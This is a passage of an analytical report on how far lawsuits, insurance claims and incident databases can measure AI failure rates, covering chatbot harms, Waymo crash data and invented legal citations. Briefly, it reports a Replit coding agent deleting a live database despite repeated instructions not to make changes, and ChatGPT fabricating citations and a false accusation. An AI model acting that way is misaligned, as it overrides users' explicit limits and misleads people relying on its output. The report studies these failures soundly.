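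The fall in harm per conversation depends on two updates to ChatGPT. The calculation uses a bad-response rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. It also assumes that every other chatbot improved at the same times, which is hard to believe. If no other chatbot had improved, the same inputs would give an overall rate of about 43% for 2025, still well below 60%, so the assumption affects the size of the fall but not its direction.

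Annual totals also hide what happened within 2025. The same inputs imply roughly these monthly figures:

| Month | Weekly US chatbot users | Conversations seeking support | Share with a bad response | Bad conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 220,000 | 60% | 130,000 |
| July 2025 | 160 million | 1 million | 60% | 630,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 1.6 million | 8% | 130,000 |

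On these figures, bad conversations peaked in the summer of 2025 and had returned to their January 2024 level by December, although chatbots had seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

Most of the lawsuits came after the estimated peak, and the California group nearly tripled between February and December 2026. Filing delays, publicity and client recruitment would each produce this pattern.

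There are also far fewer suits than failures. The two annual totals add up to 6.4 million bad conversations, so even 50 suits would be one for about every 130,000 bad conversations. If the estimate of bad conversations were ten times too high, there would still be only one suit for every 13,000. Most bad responses presumably injure nobody, and we can't learn from the suits what share cause injury.

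Better data on chatbots may not be available soon. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities don't have to publish the reports. California's law on advanced AI requires companies to report only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and it doesn't require those reports to be published either.

### Driverless cars

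Cars, by contrast, have produced few court opinions and a great deal of data. In Yu and Hutson's review, self-driving technology appeared in under 5% of the 342 federal opinions that were not about AI in legal proceedings, or at most 17 opinions in 20 years. Nobody could estimate a crash rate from 17 opinions, or from a single verdict such as *Benavides v. Tesla*.

The crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, are far more complete than any list of lawsuits, because a company has to report a qualifying crash even if nobody complains. But the reports include crashes in which another driver hit a stationary driverless car, so a report isn't proof of a failure. The count can also fall just because the reporting rules change. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of most driverless-car crashes that cause no injury and less than $1,000 of damage.

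The reports don't include mileage, but Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, publishes its own. The company announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026, so its lifetime crash total could have doubled in those seven months with no change in the crash rate.

#### Crashes per mile

Researchers can calculate a crash rate when they have both crash counts and mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), by a team at Waymo, compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. The uncertainty range was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare even over 57 million miles. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90% over 127 million miles driven up to September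 2025.

The human crash data are also incomplete. Waymo has to report even minor injury crashes, while human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes never reach police records, so the researchers adjusted the human injury crash rate upwards. Without such a correction, the comparison would make Waymo look worse than it is. The correction is an estimate, but it matters less for serious crashes because the police nearly always hear about them.

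Waymo employees carried out the study and have an obvious interest in the result. Outsiders can still check much of it because the crash reports and mileage are public, but they cannot do a similar check for chatbots.

A fair comparison of crash rates has to account for more than mileage. Tesla reported about one crash for every 6.4 million miles driven with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, and put the US average at about one for every 700,000 miles. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Teslas are newer than the average car. Some of the ninefold difference would exist even if Autopilot had no effect on safety.

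#### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared driverless cars with human drivers using insurance claims instead of crash reports. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) covers liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation from the party responsible for a crash. It compares claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims against human drivers over 200 billion miles.

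| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

The last column treats the human baseline as exact and accounts only for chance variation in Waymo's small number of claims. Even at the low end of its range for injury claims, Waymo had less than a third of the expected number.

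The range assumes that one claim doesn't make another more likely, which is reasonable for crashes in different places on different days but not for AI agents that influence each other. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over dangerous AI models. A suit like this could establish exactly how many agents took part in an incident and still not yield a failure rate per run.

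Insurance claims can support a rate where lawsuits can't because insurers record them much earlier. Most people injured in a crash make a claim without ever suing. A lawsuit that settles drops out of the trial record but stays in the insurer's files as a paid claim. The insurer also knows how many vehicles it covers and can estimate how far they travel, so it can calculate claims per vehicle or per mile. It has the same kind of records for human drivers.

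#### What insurers' habits do to the numbers

A paid claim still isn't a finding of fault. *Settled Out of Court* (1970), a study of insurance adjusters by the sociologist H. Laurence Ross, found that adjusters replace the law of negligence with simple rules, such as blaming the rear driver in a rear-end collision. They also pay some small, doubtful claims because fighting them would cost more. A claims rate therefore includes crashes that were not the insured driver's fault. It also misses crashes where the injured person never filed a claim.

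These errors may not cancel out in the comparison, though they mostly would if insurers treated Waymo and human drivers alike. Waymo's cars record video and sensor data, which can defeat a weak claim that another insurer would have paid. But people may be quicker to claim against a large technology company than against an individual driver.

Video could explain some of the reduction, but hardly all of it. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the company would have had to use video to avoid 24 of the 26 expected injury claims. Video also wouldn't explain the large reduction in injury crashes in NHTSA's reports.

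Claims leave out failures that hurt nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. No child was injured, so these failures produced no injury claims. The school district found the violations with cameras on its buses.

### Invented legal citations

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such invented material, which had about 700 entries by the end of 2025. Charlotin said that autumn that new decisions were arriving at two or three a day, up from about two a week before the spring. At that pace, the total would have been well past 1,000 by December 2026.

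The invented citations turn up in disputes about something other than AI, such as a contract or a divorce. Many of the federal opinions on AI in legal proceedings that Yu and Hutson found also come from such disputes. Most of the filters that affect chatbot cases therefore don't apply, because nobody has to suffer an injury from the AI, find a lawyer or file a claim about it.

Fabricated citations are also unusually easy to detect. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up every case a brief relies on, and judges and their clerks routinely check citations. A search of a legal database will usually show whether a case exists. Deciding whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, by contrast, can take years of discovery and expert testimony.

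Some errors still get through. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew their own rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out AI-generated errors in them. An AI's wrong description of a real case is harder to catch than an invented case, because someone has to read the real case to find the error. A judge who spots a false citation may also ignore it, leaving no decision for Charlotin to record.

#### Measured error rates

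Researchers have tested legal AI tools directly, by asking them questions and checking the answers.

- Dahl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked general-purpose models about randomly chosen federal cases. The models gave false answers between 58% of the time (GPT-4) and 88% of the time (Llama 2).
- Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools sold to lawyers by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which look up documents before they answer. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.
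- Vals AI, a testing company, compared several AI products with lawyers on legal research questions in October 2025. The AI products answered about 80% accurately and the lawyers 71%.

The tests used different questions and scoring, so their results don't form a trend. They also don't measure how often AI invents cases. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a real case that didn't support the point. Invented cases are probably a small share of the errors made by tools that search a real database. The tools have also changed since the first two tests.

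Still, the best tools were almost certainly making fewer errors in late 2025 than the general-purpose models of 2023, while Charlotin's count was growing faster than ever. The most likely reason is that far more people were using AI to write legal documents. Many were representing themselves in court, without access to specialist tools or the training to check a general chatbot's output.

#### The missing denominator

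Nobody knows how many court filings people write with the help of AI. Seven hundred decisions could come from 70,000 AI-assisted filings, of which 1 in 100 led to a decision, or from 7 million, of which 1 in 10,000 did. Courts receive enough filings for either number to be possible, and most courts don't require people to disclose AI use.

The count also depends on how carefully people check their drafts. Suppose an AI tool invents a case in 1% of its answers, and a typical brief draws on 20 answers. About 18% of drafts will then contain an invented case. Out of 100,000 drafts, the numbers might be:

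| | Careful lawyers | Less careful lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an invented case | 18,200 | 18,200 |
| Share corrected before filing | 95% | 90% |
| Filings with an invented case | 910 | 1,820 |
| Decisions, if courts write about half | 455 | 910 |

The number of decisions doubles although the tool hasn't changed. Even a better tool could increase the number, if lawyers came to trust it and stopped checking its output.

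Unlike chatbot conversations, most court filings are public, so outsiders could draw a random sample, look up every citation and calculate the share of filings that contain an invented case, including those that no judge noticed. To turn that share into a failure rate for AI, they would also have to know which filings people had written with AI, and this is rarely apparent from a filing without a false citation.

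## How much weight a litigated case deserves as safety evidence

For most kinds of AI failure, nobody has published a rate comparable to Waymo's crashes per mile, so court cases may be the best evidence available. How much weight they deserve depends on the question. A single chat log can be enough to prove that a failure is possible, but we may learn very little about how common the failure is, even from a hundred complaints.

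### Failure rates from case counts

An analyst who has removed the groundless cases can turn the passage-probability identity around:

failure rate = valid cases ÷ (exposure × overall passage probability)

Suppose people have used a system 100 million times, 10 valid cases have resulted, and an analyst thinks that between 0.1% and 10% of failures lead to a case. If 10% do, there were 100 failures, or 1 in a million uses. If 0.1% do, there were 10,000 failures, or 1 in 10,000 uses.

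Chance widens the range further. A count of 10 is compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 18, which stretches the range to between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 5,400. This assumes the cases arose independently, and the range would be wider still if a few lawyers had filed them together. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when a range spans more than a factor of 100, and this one already does.

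With 1,000 cases instead of 10, chance would add very little uncertainty to the estimated failure rate. The estimate would still be uncertain by a factor of 100, because the passage probability would still be uncertain by that much.

#### When there are no cases

An absence of cases can set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the expected number of cases is three, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. Failure rates that imply more than three expected cases are therefore hard to reconcile with a count of zero. For a million uses and a passage probability of 1%, the 95% upper bound is:

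3 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.01) = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

As many as 300 failures could have occurred without a single case. The bound depends heavily on the passage probability:

| Passage probability | Upper bound on the failure rate after a million uses with no cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 3 in 100 |

A developer could get the bound in the 1% row by reviewing 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finding no failures. That would be much better evidence, because the reviewers would know how many conversations they had read, while the analyst has to guess the passage probability.

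The right passage probability here is the chance that a failure has already led to a case. For a model released three months ago, that chance is close to zero, so an absence of suits is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

### Estimating the failures nobody sees

Statisticians have several methods for estimating a total from an incomplete list. Each needs something that court records don't supply.

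#### Inverse probability weighting

This method counts each observed case as 1 ÷ p cases, where p is the chance that a case of that kind is observed. Suppose a developer faces eight suits over severe injuries and two over minor ones. If 2% of failures that cause severe injuries lead to a suit, each of the eight suits counts as 50 failures. If 0.1% of failures that cause minor injuries lead to a suit, each of the two suits counts as 1,000.

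(8 × 50) + (2 × 1,000) = 2,400 failures

The method gives the most weight to the cases that analysts know least about, the two minor suits, which supply five-sixths of the total. If the passage probability for minor injuries were 0.05%, the estimate would rise to 4,400. If one of the two minor suits were groundless, it would fall to 1,400.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for this kind of weighting. The recorded characteristics of a case must account for any link between what happened in it and whether anyone observes it. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being observed. Lawsuits probably violate both conditions. Lawyers choose clients partly for qualities that no dataset records, such as how sympathetic a jury would find the client. And some failures, including most near misses, have no realistic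 chance of leading to a suit, so weighting the cases that do cannot account for them.

The larger obstacle is that nobody has measured how likely an AI failure is to reach court. Mengesha and colleagues come closest by describing which incidents are likely to get into a public database. They rate the likelihood as high for a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral, moderate for bias cases that people pursue in court, and low for a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. But they give no percentages, and an incident's chance of getting into a database may differ from its chance of reaching court.

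#### Worst-case bounds

*Partial identification* means finding the full range of values that fit the data instead of a single estimate. The economist Charles Manski developed the best-known version, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that his bounds require almost no assumptions beyond the observed data.

Suppose a developer has had 1,000 disputes. Reviewers could examine only 50 of them, and found that the model had failed in 20. If the model failed in none of the other 950, it failed in 2% of all disputes (20 of 1,000). If it failed in all 950, it failed in 97% (970 of 1,000). The range is 95 percentage points wide, which equals the share of disputes that nobody examined. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the general rule that the width grows in proportion to the missing share, and shows that narrowing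 the range requires more data or more assumptions.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose applying these bounds to the AI Incident Database to see how far unreported incidents could explain an apparent link between automation and harm. They devote one paragraph to the idea and don't calculate any bounds. For a failure rate, the bounds would be too wide to be much use. If analysts know of 10 failures in 100 million uses and nobody has examined the rest, the rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to nearly 100%. Only the lower bound is informative, and an incident count already provides it.

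The bounds are more useful when the uncertain cases are few and identifiable. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cataloged 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, systems that act through software tools. The agent itself had acted in 380 of these events, and 33% of those 380 had caused real harm. The agent's role was debatable in 113 of the 487 records, and depending on how these are classified, the share that caused harm could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%. That range accounts for doubts about labels but not for undisclosed events.

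An assumption about selection can also narrow the range. Let r be the share of tried cases in which the model failed, and let λ be how likely a case with a failure is to reach trial relative to a case without one. The share of failures among all disputes is then:

r ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)r)

*AccretionLink* (2026), which is about a privacy problem rather than lawsuits, proves that limits on λ give limits on the overall share, and that r alone can't identify that share without them. In the malpractice study, the ratio of trial rates (10% with an error, 23% without) gives a λ of 0.43. If λ for AI cases lies between one-third and 3, and the model failed in 40% of tried cases, it failed in between 18% and 67% of all disputes. That range is still wide, but it is narrower than 2% to 97%, and the assumption behind it is explicit.

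#### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method can estimate the total number of incidents from two overlapping lists.

Suppose 20 incidents led to lawsuits and the press reported 60 incidents, including 15 of those 20. The press then covered 75% of the incidents that led to lawsuits. If it covered the same share of all incidents, there were 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80 in total. Together, the lawsuits and press reports cover 65 different incidents, so about 15 were neither litigated nor reported.

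This works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But a lawsuit clearly makes press coverage more likely, because journalists read complaints. Suppose the press reported 10 of the 15 shared incidents only because someone sued. Without those reports, the press list would have had 50 incidents, of which 5 also led to suits, and the estimate would be 20 × 50 ÷ 5 = 200 instead of 80.

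The estimate can be too low even if neither list influences the other. A teenager's death is likely to reach both the courts and the newspapers, while a wrongly rejected job application is likely to reach neither. Using two incident databases instead doesn't solve the problem, since Mengesha and colleagues think the two main ones draw on many of the same sources.

More complex versions of the method can allow for some of these differences. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used one to estimate that existing records had missed between 6,210 and 15,701 deaths. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicate reports while building their registry, but they declined to infer anything about undisclosed events from the overlap because they had not sampled their sources at random. That caution seems right for lawsuits too, and an estimate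 from suits and press reports is probably best read as a minimum.

### What a payment or a verdict adds

Often the question is whether the AI system failed in one particular case. A *likelihood ratio* measures how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that it did. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system failed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system didn't. Multiplying the earlier odds of failure by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

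No one has measured these ratios for AI cases, but the malpractice claims that Studdert and colleagues reviewed provide a rough guide. Science News' *Legal Debate* reports that 73% of claims with merit led to payment. HealthDay reports that 72% of claims without an error went unpaid, so 28% were paid. The likelihood ratio for a payment is therefore 73 ÷ 28, or about 2.6.

Combining the trial rates and results from the same claims gives a ratio for each way a claim can end. For example, 10% of claims with an error went to trial and plaintiffs won 43% of those trials, so 4.3% of claims with an error ended in a plaintiff's verdict. The last column starts from the 63% of injury claims that involved an error.

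| How the claim ended | Claims with an error | Claims without an error | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an error, given this ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid out of court | 69% | 26% | 2.6 | 82% |
| Plaintiff's verdict | 4.3% | 2.1% | 2.1 | 78% |
| Closed out of court without payment | 21% | 51% | 0.4 | 41% |
| Defense verdict | 5.7% | 21% | 0.3 | 32% |

A plaintiff's verdict turns out to be no better as evidence of an error than an out-of-court payment. Juries did favor claims with an error, but claims without one were more than twice as likely to reach trial, which cancels about half of that advantage. (Only about 49 claims ended in a plaintiff's verdict, so the gap between 2.1 and 2.6 could easily be chance.)

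Nearly a third of the defense verdicts involved an error, so a defense verdict is far from proof that nothing went wrong.

Some scholars would reject the ratio for settlements. A 1996 analysis from the Harvard Medical Practice Study found that a claim's merits did not affect whether it settled, which implies a ratio of about 1. *What We Know About Malpractice Settlements* argues that this finding conflicts with two decades of other research, in which stronger claims did better. The later evidence is more convincing, but it concerns doctors and their insurers. An AI company might pay a weak claim to avoid publicity, which would bring the ratio closer to 1.

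Analysts can multiply ratios only for independent events. Two unrelated payments would have a combined ratio of about 7. A global settlement with many claimants, like Character.AI's, is closer to a single decision, so counting it once per family would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Weight by question

The likelihood ratios above concern fault in a single case, whereas safety analysis usually concerns the system as a whole. No published source sets out how much each kind of court evidence should count towards each question, so the table is this report's own synthesis.

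| | Can it happen? | How does it happen? | How bad can it get? | How often? | Which developer is worse? | Is it improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One well-documented case | Can settle it | Strong | Strong, as a minimum | At least once | Almost nothing | Can show that a problem persists |
| Many complaints | Moderate if independent | Moderate if they independently describe the same sequence | Moderate | A minimum, or a very wide range | Weak | Weak |
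| A settlement | Weak | Nothing | Weak | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A plaintiff's verdict | Moderate | Depends on the exhibits | Moderate, if the jury decided the cause | Nothing | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| A defense verdict | Weak evidence against | Depends on the exhibits | Weak | Nothing | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| No suits | Weak evidence against | Nothing | Weak | An upper limit, if the passage probability is known | Weak | Weak |

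#### Whether a failure can happen

One litigated case can be enough to show that a chatbot is capable of a harmful response. Suppose engineers think there is only a 1% chance that their chatbot would ever give a user instructions for self-harm, and then an independent expert authenticates a log in which it did. Such a log might be 1,000 times as likely to exist if the chatbot can do this than if it can't, which would raise the chance from 1% to 91%. An unverified excerpt in a complaint might be perhaps 10 times as likely, which would raise the chance only to about 9%.

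The log of the model's output is the evidence that matters, so the legal result may add nothing. Mark Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI, even though ChatGPT had invented the accusation against him. A defense verdict is evidence that the failure didn't happen only if the jury found that the model never produced the output.

An absence of suits is weak evidence that a failure can't happen. If a model failed once in 10,000 uses and 1% of failures led to suits, a million uses would produce one suit on average, with a 37% chance of none. Someone who initially thought the model was as likely to have this flaw as to be free of it should still put the chance of the flaw at 27% after seeing no suits.

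#### How it happens

Explaining a failure takes logs, code or internal test results, all of which discovery can produce. A verdict or settlement alone doesn't show why a system failed, and even judges' opinions often lack technical detail. Of the 342 opinions about AI disputes that Yu, Hutson and colleagues examined, leaving out those about AI in legal proceedings, 136 didn't specify the technology beyond calling it AI.

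Public incident reports have the same weakness. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that incident databases mostly hold high-level information, while developers can collect much fuller data about their own systems. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records didn't show how the safeguards had performed. A court file that does show this is therefore valuable even if nobody knows how typical the case is.

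A few cases can also expose a gap in testing, even without an estimate of how often such failures occur. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still do that.

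#### How bad it can get

A well-documented death shows that a system can contribute to harm at least that severe. Causation is usually the hardest part to establish, because people who use chatbots also die for unrelated reasons. A verdict for the plaintiff helps if the jury had to decide what caused the injury. The size of the award is a poor measure of severity because it partly reflects the victim's lost income.

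Lawsuits can't show how severe a typical failure is. If 1% of injuries are severe and each is 20 times as likely as a milder one to lead to a suit, about 17% of suits will involve a severe injury.

Litigated cases are also an unreliable guide to whether the worst harms are becoming more severe. Trout and colleagues infer that the upper limit of severity seems to be rising, because the cases went from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025 and 2026. They may be right, since AI systems have become far more capable. But the severity of the worst harm on record can only stay the same or increase, and it tends to increase as more people use a product, even if each use is no more dangerous than before.

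#### How often it happens

The number of litigated cases is weak evidence of how often a model fails. Ten cases in 100 million uses could result from a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 if 0.1% of failures lead to litigated cases, or from a rate of 1 in a million if 10% do. The likelihood ratio between these explanations is 1, so the cases give no reason to prefer either.

A verdict or settlement concerns one event, so it doesn't help estimate how often a model fails. Discovery could help if it produced a random sample of ordinary conversations, like the one the *New York Times* obtained from OpenAI.

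Payments are no better than lawsuits as a measure of how often harm occurs. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* examines US payments from 1991 to 2025 for surgical mistakes that should never occur, such as leaving an object inside a patient. These mistakes are relatively easy to prove from the medical record, so they probably make up a larger share of paid claims than of all preventable harm. The study therefore advises against using its counts as an index of surgical safety. Chatbot failures could be overrepresented in the same way, because a transcript can make a claim unusually easy to prove.

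#### Which developer is worse

Suppose two chatbots have equal use, and one has 30 suits while the other has 10. Srivastava and Sah suggest a statistic called the *E-value* for judging how easily a hidden factor could explain such a gap. For a risk ratio RR, it is:

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

With a ratio of 3, the E-value is about 5.4. To explain the gap completely, a hidden factor such as users' age would have to be associated with both the choice of chatbot and the risk of harm by a factor of at least 5.4. The gap therefore looks fairly solid against hidden factors of this kind, but a difference in passage probability could explain it alone. If the first chatbot's failures are three times as likely to lead to a suit, the two chatbots have the same failure rate.

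A threefold difference in passage probability seems quite possible, because a famous company attracts more lawyers and journalists. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases overrepresent large AI companies in the English-speaking world, and they found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any company registered with the SEC except Alphabet. Openness can also count against a company. Kumar and colleagues found that vendors with mature disclosure programs were more visible in their registry, and they advise against using it to rank vendors.

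Court files can reveal that a developer ignored its own warnings, which is a good reason to think poorly of that developer. The files don't show whether its rivals behaved better, because nobody has forced them to hand over their documents.

#### Whether things are improving

A rise in lawsuits per use doesn't necessarily mean that models are failing more often, because verdicts, advertising and coordinated filing all change the share of failures that lead to suits. If that share stayed at 1% every year, a doubling of suits per use would mean that the failure rate had doubled.

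*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes what a better trend estimate would need besides incident reports. Its model uses a measure of exposure, an adjustment for reporting delays, and Google search data as an indicator of public attention. A similar model might work for lawsuits, though the delays are longer and a single verdict can change how many people sue.

Trout and colleagues included lawsuits in a trend estimate. They averaged four series (a count of lawsuits, incident reports, and disclosures from two companies) and divided the average by an index of use. The ratio fell by more than 80% from 2023 to 2025. To test this result, they removed one or two series at a time in every possible combination, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions.

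That is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but it can't rule out a bias that the series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that people become less likely to report AI incidents as the technology becomes routine, which would lower the ratio without any improvement in safety. Their count of 173 suits also came from a search that included the names of training datasets, so it probably contains copyright disputes unrelated to safety. They call their conclusion "directional but not definitive", which seems fair.

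A single case can show that a fix was incomplete, if a verified log shows the same failure in a new version after the developer announced that it had solved the problem. The overall failure rate may still have fallen.

### Should court cases guide safety work?

The argument for using court cases is that no other source combines so much detail with such severe harm. Safety tests don't involve real victims, and a developer's logs usually end when the conversation does. A court file may contain the conversation, the medical records and the company's internal messages. An analyst who discards the file as unrepresentative may lose the only detailed account of how a chatbot contributed to a death. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) recommends that researchers, developers and lawyers study litigation databases together, partly to design better evaluations.

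The argument against giving litigated cases much weight is that safety teams may end up working on whatever is easiest to sue over. Yu, Hutson and colleagues argue that outcomes in federal court depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing law recognizes, which leaves out most near misses. They also think the legal system rewards companies more for disclosure than for preventing harm. *Walters* fits that concern because OpenAI's disclaimers helped the company win but did nothing to make ChatGPT more accurate.

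Lawsuit counts could give a very distorted picture of which failures injure the most people. Suppose one kind of failure injures 10,000 people, of whom 1 in 10,000 sues, and another injures 100 people, of whom 1 in 10 sues. The first leads to one suit and the second to ten. A safety team that divided its time by number of suits would spend ten times as long on the second kind, even though it injured a hundredth as many people.

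Much of this disagreement goes away if cases determine what to test for and measured rates determine how much effort each problem gets. One well-documented case is reason enough to write a test. Test results, a random sample of conversations, or a log of near misses can then show how common the failure is. Kumar and colleagues similarly recommend using their registry to find gaps in tests, but not to set priorities by the number of records.

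If a failure is very rare, depends on months of conversation, and kills people, a test may never reproduce it and a random sample may never include it. Court cases could then be nearly the only evidence. It would be reasonable to act on a few strong cases without knowing the failure rate, just as investigators act on a single plane crash.

### Entering a case in a safety analysis

The procedure below is also this report's synthesis, though several steps borrow from existing practice.

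1. *Identify the model version.* Record the version, the date of the alleged failure and any safeguards that were switched on. Srivastava and Sah recommend recording how much the system could do without human approval, which most incident databases leave out. If the court file doesn't contain a detail, write "unknown". Silence about a safeguard isn't evidence that there was none.
2. *Record the procedural stage.* Note whether the case has produced only allegations, a ruling on law, or findings of fact, and update the entry as the case proceeds. Cen and colleagues found that most AI cases had not reached a final judgment, and that disputes over evidence often appear only in poorly indexed orders deep in the docket.
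3. *Give a source for each fact.* A single case can contain an authenticated log, a disputed claim about causation and a lawyer's guess about how the model works. Label each one separately.
4. *Estimate exposure.* Use the number of comparable uses of the same version over the same period. For a failure in conversations about suicide, that means conversations about suicide, not all conversations.
5. *Link related cases.* Group suits that concern the same event, share a law firm or repeat the same text. Trout and colleagues found four disputes that a litigation database had listed twice, including *Walters*, which appeared once as a state case and once as a federal one.
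6. *State the assumed passage probability.* Give a range and a reason for it, then calculate the failure rate at both ends. If the results differ by more than a factor of 100, use the case for other questions and don't estimate a rate.

An entry for *Walters v. OpenAI* might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in ChatGPT, May 2023; which one is unknown |
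| Procedural stage | Summary judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Source of each fact | False accusation: ChatGPT's output, which the court accepted as false. OpenAI's precautions: the company's expert, whom Walters didn't rebut |
| Exposure | Requests to summarize a lawsuit in spring 2023; no public figure |
| Linked cases | State and federal filings of the same claim, counted once |
| Assumed passage probability | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, a guess based on how rarely a false summary injures anyone |
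| Supports | ChatGPT could invent an accusation of embezzlement against a real person in 2023 |
| Doesn't support | Any estimate of how often it did so, or whether later versions still do |
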